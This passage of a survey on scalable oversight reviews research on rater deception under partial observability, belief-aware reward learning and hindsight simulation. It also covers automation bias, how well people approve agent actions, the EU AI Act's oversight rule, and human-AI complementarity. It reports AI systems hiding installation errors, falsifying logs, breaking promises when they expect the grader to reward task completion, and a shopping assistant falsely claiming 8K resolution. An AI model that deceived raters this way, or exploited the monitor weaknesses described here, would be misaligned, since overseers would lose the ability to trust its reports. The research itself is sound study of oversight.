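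| It failed; error shown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It failed; error hidden | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Training with the more trusting rater produces an agent that writes short logs and hides errors. Training with the sceptical rater produces one that writes long logs when the installation works and hides errors when it fails. This second agent's apparent return is 0.68, compared with 0.3 for an agent that writes short, honest logs, but its true return is 0.48 instead of 0.6. Telling raters to be more suspicious therefore reduces the reward for hiding errors, but it can also lead the agent to waste their time with long logs.

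Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if the same events always produce the same observation and training settles on a policy that looks best but isn't. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to the rater, this policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so the gap between the two returns is larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. It can only grow if the overestimate rises, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate falls, which is overjustification. The result also covers DPO, but it doesn't give the size of the loss in true return.

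*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same distinction between apparent and true return to AI agents, since evaluators may lack the time or ability to assess everything an agent did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one condition, the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the organisation's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, it believed that the grader rewarded honesty while leadership demanded that the task be finished. A version from early in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 40% of the time in the first condition and 24% in the second. For a later version the gap was much wider, and the rate fell to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The later version's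 willingness to falsify a log also depended much more on this belief. These results suggest that more training can make a model's honesty depend more on what it expects the grader to reward. They don't test the theorem, because the experiment changed what the model believed about the grader, not what the grader could see.

### Crediting a rating to what the rater believed

Ratings are more useful when the developer knows what the rater believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows that they thought the hand was holding the ball can interpret their approval as approval of grasping, and reward grasping instead of placing the hand in front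 of the ball.

The 2024 paper described beliefs as probabilities over complete courses of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in *features*, such as whether code is valid or a story is scary. Their belief model has four parts:

- the features that the rater cares about
- how strongly each feature is really present in each course of events
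- how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present, given what they saw
- any limits on which rewards the features could have

The true return is the sum of each feature's reward times its real strength, and the rating is the same sum computed with the strengths the rater believes. If the developer knows the whole belief model, only the rewards are unknown, and finding them means solving linear equations.

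Suppose a rater scores two pieces of valid code that each contain a security vulnerability. The rater misses the vulnerability in the first piece and gives it 3, then notices the one in the second and gives it −2. Ordinary training would treat the first piece as good code. Because the developer knows that the rater missed the first vulnerability, the belief model can correct the score. It attributes the 3 to validity alone, which makes a vulnerability worth −2 − 3 = −5 and the first piece's corrected score 3 − 5 = −2.

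Without the second piece of code, the ratings would fit any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as all the changes to the return function that would leave every rating the same. They prove that it disappears if the real features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features that the rater believes they see in various observations. Roughly, raters can miss a fault most of the time, as long as they sometimes notice every kind of fault. Prior knowledge can also remove some of the ambiguity. In one of their examples, a developer knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons, and vice versa, so the developer can infer a child's taste for scariness without showing them a scary story.

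In the date program example, raters who have never heard of the century rule never believe that a program breaks it, so a developer can't learn from their ratings how much they would mind. The developer could find out by pointing out the error in a few programs before raters score them.

Some ambiguity is harder to remove. In Lang and colleagues' original installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The ratings give only an average of the two cases, so a reward function that strongly favours suppression can fit them perfectly, and more ratings of the same logs won't rule it out.

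Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training in four simple cases with synthetic raters whose beliefs they knew. Standard training never found the best policy, and belief-aware training found it in three cases. They attribute one of those three to luck because, according to the theory, the ratings did not determine the answer. They also prove that errors in the inferred return stay small if errors in the assumed beliefs are small enough, but the proof applies only where there is no ambiguity.

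Raters' preferences can also depend on what they believe an agent can do. Someone who thinks a robot is sure-footed may prefer a short path along a ledge, and training on that preference would be dangerous if the robot is clumsy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences. A model of raters' beliefs that covered only what happened on the screen would miss this effect.

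### Where the beliefs could come from

A developer can't learn the beliefs from the ratings alone, for the reason that Armstrong and Mindermann gave about biases. Nor can anyone list all the features a rater cares about. Lang and Forré show that the developer doesn't need the rater's own list. A richer model will do if it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the correct belief model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity. They propose to build one from the internal activations of a capable AI model:

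1. Give what the rater saw to a version of the model that understands it only as well as the rater did.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the ratings from that version's activations.
3. Apply the same formula to the full model's activations when it reads the complete record.

In the error log example, the formula would learn from the visible log that people value working software. The full model would then also use the suppressed error and score the installation as a failure.

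The first step is the most speculative. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. But a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its activations, which might still represent a vulnerability that the rater missed. An earlier version of the model may also miss different things than a person would.

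The step is easier if the rater lacks information rather than skill, because the developer can then use the same model and give it only what the rater read. This is ordinary RLHF, except that the developer gives the reward model the rater's log instead of the full record while fitting it. The change looks small enough to test now. However, Lang and Forré report no experiments, and the proposal relies on the AI model representing human concepts in a form that a linear formula can extract. There is evidence that this holds for some concepts, but it would need to hold for everything that raters care about.

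### Rating after the outcome

Another option is to have raters wait until they know the outcome of the advice before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the value of advice depends on what people do with it, so someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences. The advice itself influences that prediction. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, because the customer finds out that the claim is false only after buying the television.

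*Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS) simulates outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful. After a customer has talked to the assistant and made a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the assistant can't raise its rating by making the customer expect too much.

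Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, with a larger Llama model playing the customers, the evaluators and the simulator. They scored a customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, one model earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average benefit was higher, at 0.18.

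They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, asked an assistant about three products with hidden features, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
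|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would see almost no difference between the two assistants. The results are good evidence that simulated outcomes can improve advice for real people. But participants had assigned requirements and spent no money of their own, and no human supplied the training feedback. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customers with people, and the simulated customers chose the same shop as the human majority in all ten scenarios tested. With only ten scenarios, though, a simulator that matched people 75% of the time would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time.

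### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model to predict outcomes. The average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but remained far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. They argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it tells the customer.

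This argument is weaker if the errors favour particular choices. Suppose that televisions of brand X meet the requirement 40% of the time but the simulator puts this at 90%, while brand Y meets it 80% of the time and the simulator gets this right. Ignoring price, recommending X is worth 0.8 in the simulation and −0.2 in reality, and recommending Y is worth 0.6 in both. The assistant would learn to recommend X, steering customers towards the simulator's error even though it can't change that error. The experiment with a weaker simulator doesn't rule this out, because the researchers didn't introduce errors of this kind.

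An accurate simulation may also show the evaluator too little. In one example from the study, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The simulation covered only the product the customer bought, so the evaluator never learned about the cheaper one. This is again partial observability, but of the outcome rather than the conversation. Revealing the facts about all three products would solve the problem here, but most real decisions involve more alternatives.

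The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps shown. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the one before, stopping after 10 steps can distort a comparison by up to 3.1 points, and stopping after 50 by up to 0.05. The effects of a purchase appear within a few steps, but the effects of advice about a career or a marriage take longer, and a simulator's predictions are likely to get worse the further ahead they extend.

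None of these experiments used a frontier system. Lang and colleagues worked with toy environments, and the largest assistant that Liang and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters. More capable models should make better simulators, but they may also be better at finding the outcomes that a simulator overrates.

Simulated hindsight could still reveal harms that real users never discover, such as the false beliefs that some users in Anthropic's study of Claude apparently adopted. For the date program, a simulation could jump ahead to March 2100 and show that a lease length is off by a day, if the simulator applies the century rule.

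## Why people over-trust machines

Raters and supervisors have beliefs about the AI itself as well as about what it did. One of the most important is their belief about how often it is right. People formed such beliefs about machines long before language models existed, so much of the evidence comes from *human factors*, the study of how people work with equipment such as autopilots, alarms and navigation systems.

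### Trust and reliance

Someone who receives a machine's answer can accept or reject it, and the answer can be right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define reliance by combining the two:

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
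| The machine is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

One measure of over-reliance is the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. If an AI gives 20 wrong answers and its user accepts 8 of them, over-reliance is 40%, however many correct answers the user also accepts.

Over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas *over-trust* is the belief that a machine is more reliable than it is. One can occur without the other. A programmer who knows that 5% of an AI's programs are wrong but uses them all anyway over-relies on the AI without over-trusting it. A rater who has never heard of the century rule would accept the faulty date program as readily from a colleague as from a machine. Some over-reliance is due to chance, because a person who guesses between two answers will agree with half of the machine's errors.

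In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See also treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Trust should also be specific to the task. Suppose an AI handles 95% of modern dates correctly but only 40% of dates before 1901, and one request in ten involves old dates. It is right about 90% of the time, but a user who expects 90% accuracy on every date will trust it far too much on old ones, such as those in parish registers.

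### Misuse, disuse and two kinds of error

In an influential 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways automation goes wrong. *Misuse* means relying on automation too much, and *disuse* means neglecting automation that would help. *Abuse* means that designers or managers automate tasks without considering how well people can do the work that remains. Abuse can lead to misuse when someone is left to watch a machine that almost never fails, and to disuse when the machine's alarm goes off all day.

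Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Misuse can lead to an *error of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, or an *error of commission*, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation that other information contradicts. Suppose a second AI reviews the date program. If its review doesn't mention leap years, the rater may make an error of omission by not thinking of them either. If the review says the leap-year logic is correct, the rater may make an error of commission by accepting this despite having a calendar for 1900 on the desk that contradicts it.

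*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Those without the computer did better, even though the computer was very reliable. This shows that a person with a good aid can do worse than a person alone. It doesn't show that such aids do more harm than good in real aircraft, where failures may be far rarer than in an experiment designed to study them.

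Professionals also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. A supervisor's account of what they checked is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

Over-trust is partly a problem of attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't solve this. Operators may not notice the risk beforehand, because a machine that has worked well for months gives them no reason to look. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, examined the first failure after a long run of correct behaviour. It compared wrong advice, which can trigger automation bias, with missing advice,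 which exposes complacency.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a different explanation, that over-reliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, though not always consciously, and accept the machine's answer when checking takes too much effort.

Suppose that 5% of an AI's answers are wrong, a missed error loses the user 10 minutes, and a check takes 2 minutes and always finds any error. Checking 100 answers takes 200 minutes and saves 50, so the user saves time overall by accepting every answer unchecked. Checking every answer would save time only if more than 20% of answers were wrong.

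A rater has less reason to check, because someone else loses the time when a program is faulty. If each faulty program wastes 10 hours of a law firm's time, spending 200 minutes to check 100 programs saves the firm 50 hours. But a rater who is paid per program loses the 200 minutes and gains nothing from the 50 hours saved.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether money affects how much people over-rely on AI. They asked 114 people to solve large mazes with the help of a simulated AI, and paid a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People over-relied less when the bonus was larger. This is good evidence that over-reliance is partly a response to incentives, because a bias that people couldn't control would hardly depend on a 50-cent bonus.

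Telling people they are accountable may do less. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may also be the ones who feel accountable. Paying raters for accuracy is difficult because the developer has to know the right answers, but a developer could do it for a few test items with known answers, hidden among the rest.

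### Explanations that make errors visible

Earlier experiments mostly found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance on AI, even though seeing an AI's reasoning would seem to make its mistakes easier to spot. Some explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether its answer was right or wrong, even when humans had written them. One possible reason is that an explanation makes an AI seem more trustworthy whether or not anyone checks the explanation.

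Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, an AI that estimated a meal's calories from a photograph explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient, which are nearly as hard to judge as the total.

The experiments used mazes to vary the two kinds of effort separately. People had to pick the real exit out of four, and the AI's answer was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. In some conditions, the AI also showed its path, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

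A highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones, where checking the path was much easier than solving the maze. The form of the explanation also mattered:

| What people saw in a large maze | How they could check the answer | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's chosen exit | Solve the maze | High |
| Written directions ("left, up, right…") | Trace each step | No different from seeing only the exit |
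| A highlighted path | Look for a place where it crosses a wall | Lower than with only the exit or written directions |
| A path that stopped at the wall | See that it was incomplete | Not clearly different from the full path |
| A path that turned blue after the wall | See the colour | 0% |

Only 15 people saw the blue path, each with about three wrong answers, so the last result shows that over-reliance can be very low but not that it would always be zero. The written directions didn't increase over-reliance, which is evidence against the idea that explanations make people trust the AI regardless of content.

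The experiment's main limitation is that a path through a maze is a proof that anyone can check. By contrast, an AI's argument for a medical treatment may be wrong but still clear and persuasive, with no visible sign of the error. So the experiment supports using explanations that make errors easier to find, but provides little evidence about other kinds. For the date program, a comment that it "treats every fourth year as a leap year" helps only a rater who knows the century rule, but one that mentions 29 February 1900 helps any rater with a calendar.

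### Stated confidence and fluent wording

An AI's stated confidence could help people decide which answers to check. In the earlier example, with 5 errors in 100 answers, suppose the AI marks 10 answers as doubtful and 4 of the errors are among them. Checking those 10 takes 20 minutes and saves 40, whereas checking all 100 would take more time than it saves. This works only if the answers the AI marks are more likely to be wrong than the rest. If it marked 10 answers at random, they would contain half an error on average, and checking them would take 20 minutes and save 5.

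Readers can also mistake confident prose for this kind of information, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done. People react differently to the same wording. Lee and See describe research in which dominant users tended to prefer a computer that wrote "You should definitely do this", and submissive users one that wrote "Perhaps you should do this". A hedge that makes one user check the computer's answer may therefore have little effect on another.

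Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed such cues because earlier research had linked them to trust. They avoided making the AI seem human, called its answers "suggestions", and didn't reveal its accuracy. This makes it easier to attribute their results to effort. However, a chatbot that speaks in the first person gives users many of the cues the experiment left out.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

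If people don't check a machine's answer because it is easier not to, a designer can add a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes them think before they accept the answer. Examples include a compulsory wait and a requirement that people record their own answer first.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such steps reduced people's acceptance of both wrong and correct advice, so they did not do significantly better than people without an AI. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which could make those designs hard to sell.

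A simple model shows why answering before seeing the AI's answer might have mixed results. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80% of questions with four options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. They will disagree on about 35 questions in 100. These include nearly all of the AI's 20 errors, which a person who accepted every answer would miss. But the AI is right in 16 of the 35 disagreements, so disagreement alone doesn't show the person which answer is correct. A person who always keeps their own answer will score 80%, the same as without the AI.

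Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's also takes as long as doing the task. It therefore saves no time for someone who uses an AI to work faster, but it may suit a rater or evaluator whose job is to find errors. It can't help when the task is too hard for the person to attempt.

### Algorithm aversion and expertise

People also reject machines that they should follow. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even if it does better than a person would. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people are particularly sensitive to seeing algorithms err, so they didn't tell participants during the main task whether each answer was right. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids as well as rely on them too much.

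These findings are consistent with the evidence for over-trust, because people can lose trust only over errors they notice. Someone who catches an AI in a silly spelling mistake may stop using it for work it does well, but the leap-year error doesn't reduce their trust because they never see it. If training makes the remaining errors harder to see, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, users may trust an AI more even though it has become no more reliable.

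If people over-rely on machines because checking answers takes effort, experts should over-rely on them less when a task is familiar, because they can often see at a glance whether an answer is plausible. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which compares 37 studies, offers some support for this. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who know more about a field depend less on explanations of single recommendations, since a doctor, for instance, can choose a treatment by looking at the patient's data.

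But studies disagree about whether experts show automation bias, and some find little or none in anyone. Ziadeh and Knoche think the contradictions arise partly because researchers describe their tasks poorly and seldom test the people who would use the system. The 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as novices. Expertise therefore looks like a partial safeguard, and probably a weaker one when experts check work they couldn't have done themselves.

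Having control over a system may not protect people from over-trusting it. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a "customisation bias", in which users who have adjusted a system trust it too much because they mistake its output for their own knowledge.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, so the people supervising them have to approve or watch what they do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

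This figure alone doesn't show over-reliance, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything without reading it. The difference between plans and commands fits the effort account, since reading a plan often changes what happens next and reading a command rarely does. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read, a user has to read for more than five hours, on average, to find one. That isn't worth the time if the damage would take an hour to repair, but it is if the command would delete a company's only copy of its records.

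Anthropic also tested what people do when a command is clearly dangerous. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published this result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached their 50th request may have been the ones who clicked through faster. Still, 17% is low even for the early part of a session.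 The study is strong evidence that an approval step can fail most of the time when the people approving have little at stake.

Many users avoid the requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used this mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

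That interpretation is plausible, but the data don't show whether users would notice a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's data on customers who build their own agents are also worrying. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, though Anthropic can't see checks that happen outside its own systems.

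Monitoring also changes the error a tired supervisor is likely to make. A user who clicks "approve" on a dangerous command makes an error of commission. When the agent runs by itself, the same inattention leads to an error of omission, because the user doesn't have to make a decision. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, which draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, lists what a person needs to supervise an agent: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a sufficient view of its actions, meaningful control, and the chance to intervene in time. Someone who glances at an agent once an hour may have a stop button but lack a sufficient view of its actions and the chance to intervene in time.

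### Rare harms and false alarms

People who watch for something rare get worse at spotting it over time, a problem psychologists study as *vigilance*. They also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After 200 harmless commands, a supervisor expects the next one to be harmless too and spends less time on it. This may partly explain what happened to Anthropic's testers late in their sessions.

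An automatic alarm can direct a supervisor's attention, but it creates another problem if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that an alarm detects 80% of harmful actions and goes off for 5% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the alarm goes off for 80 of them
- 99,900 are harmless, and the alarm goes off for 4,995 of them

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, about 1.6%, are real. A supervisor who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 98% of the time but will miss all 80 real cases. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and noted that designers often ignore how rare the condition is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%.

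An alarm like this one can still be useful. If a careful check takes 2 minutes, reviewing every action takes about 33 hours for each harmful action found. Reviewing only the alarms takes about 2 hours for each, but misses the 20 harmful actions that triggered no alarm. It is hard to keep people careful through thousands of false alarms. If reviewers rejected harmful actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 11 of the original 100 harmful actions.

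A developer could add harmless test cases that look dangerous and tell supervisors immediately when they miss one. This would make targets less rare, give people feedback, and measure how well they are doing. The test cases would have to resemble real failures closely, or supervisors would learn to recognise the tests.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written automation bias into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

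- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These duties don't apply yet. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

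The second item requires awareness, which doesn't necessarily reduce over-reliance. In an experiment with solo operators and two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense because a person who knows about the bias can question a recommendation, but that knowledge doesn't reveal a problem the machine didn't flag. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. On this evidence, a warning might lead some people to reject more bad recommendations, but it would be little help to someone monitoring an agent that runs by itself.

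Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Checking separately could be important, because in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two were as likely as solo operators to miss problems and follow wrong directives. If two people each independently accept 30% of false matches, they both accept only 9% of them. But if they make the same mistakes, for instance because both see the same high match score, the second check adds little.

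*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can explain the bias in a manual and include a clear override button, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases each person reviews in an hour and whether anyone who overrides the machine has to justify it.

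## What happens when AI assists human evaluators

An evaluator who can't check an AI's work unaided can ask an AI for help, and much of scalable oversight depends on that help making people better judges. The aim is *complementarity*, which means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. This should be possible whenever the two make different mistakes. In experiments since 2022, humans and AIs have often made different mistakes, but complementarity has been much less common.

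### An early success and a simpler explanation

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people hard multiple-choice questions, testing either factual knowledge or reading comprehension, and a chatbot that often got them wrong. People who could talk to the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. For example, a participant could ask it, in a fresh conversation for each possible answer, whether that answer was true or false.

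If so, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations went with worse answers on the factual questions. People who reached the right answer had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, and people who reached a wrong one had sent 5.6. In a replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, length made no difference.

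This doesn't show that cross-examination does harm, since people probably talk for longer about questions they find hard. But it fits a simpler strategy, which is to answer when you know the answer and accept the chatbot's answer when you don't. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives a score of 47.5%. A chatbot is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. The simple strategy then scores

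0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%,

which beats both of them, although nobody has found a mistake by examining what the chatbot wrote. The advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the person knows.

### Questions that people couldn't answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on which most people would have little to contribute: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers told participants the model was right most of the time. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

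People working alone were right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the model's help they reached 71%, significantly worse than the model's own 75%, so they would have done better to accept its first answer every time.

Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had first got wrong, so they weren't simply copying it. But their total score of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model happened to support the correct answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. These methods may stop working with more capable models, which might defend a wrong answer without contradicting themselves.

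Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. They moved less towards its first answer than the other half did, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the improvement from talking to the model didn't differ significantly between the groups. The benefit when the model was wrong comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested separately.

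In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to other sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI, or roughly 16 hours per person in total. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without, so their research did not improve on GPT-4's own accuracy of 75%.

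The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Supporting information is easy to find for a wrong answer because most of the statements in it may be true. Someone who checks the date program's month lengths and ordinary leap years will find both correct and trust the program more, although neither check tests how the program handles 1900.

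Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have helped people who were weak at research and held back those who were strong, but this group was too small to show that, and people were not randomly assigned to it.

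### Results on other tasks

These disappointing results are not unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction. Combinations tended to do worse than the better partner on decision-making tasks and better on creation tasks. They also tended to outperform both partners when the human was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it. This pattern is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is better than the human.

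The form of the help matters too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did achieve complementarity in fact-checking, by dividing the items between people and the AI and by giving the people AI assistance. Raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict. Showing them the verdict led to over-reliance. Raters who see only the evidence have no verdict to copy, so they have to reach their own conclusion.

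In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success would extend to other work. They collected 1,886 items on subjects such as science, long documents and deception, and compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini. On the items held back for testing, the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. Using the human answer when the model was unsure raised accuracy to 69.3%. The study had almost no chance of reliably detecting an effect this small, so the result is consistent with no gain.

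The study also tested two kinds of help on items where the model had low confidence. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people agreeing with the model when it was correct. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

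In the other, the model broke each item into smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure of to a person. This seemed to help with long documents and factual searches but not with detecting deception, because the model's questions were about the wrong things. For a conversation in which an assistant might be acting suspiciously while talking about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening. The test covered only 122 items across eight datasets, so the results for each kind of task are rough. Even so, the gardening example shows how breaking up a task can fail, even when every piece is easy to judge, if no piece contains the question that matters.

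### Opportunity and risk

The study by Shi and colleagues is the largest of these and gives the clearest account of how AI help affects human judgement. Its 3,957 items come from eight datasets and resemble real oversight work. For example, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, and whether an agent's transcript showed sabotage. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, and for each item the most common answer among three raters counted as a human committee's answer.

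Overall accuracy can't show whether two judges would be useful to each other, so the researchers use two other measures:

- *Opportunity* is the share of all items that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong. These are the errors that a human could correct.
- *Risk* is the share that the AI gets right and the human gets wrong. On these, listening to the human would do harm.

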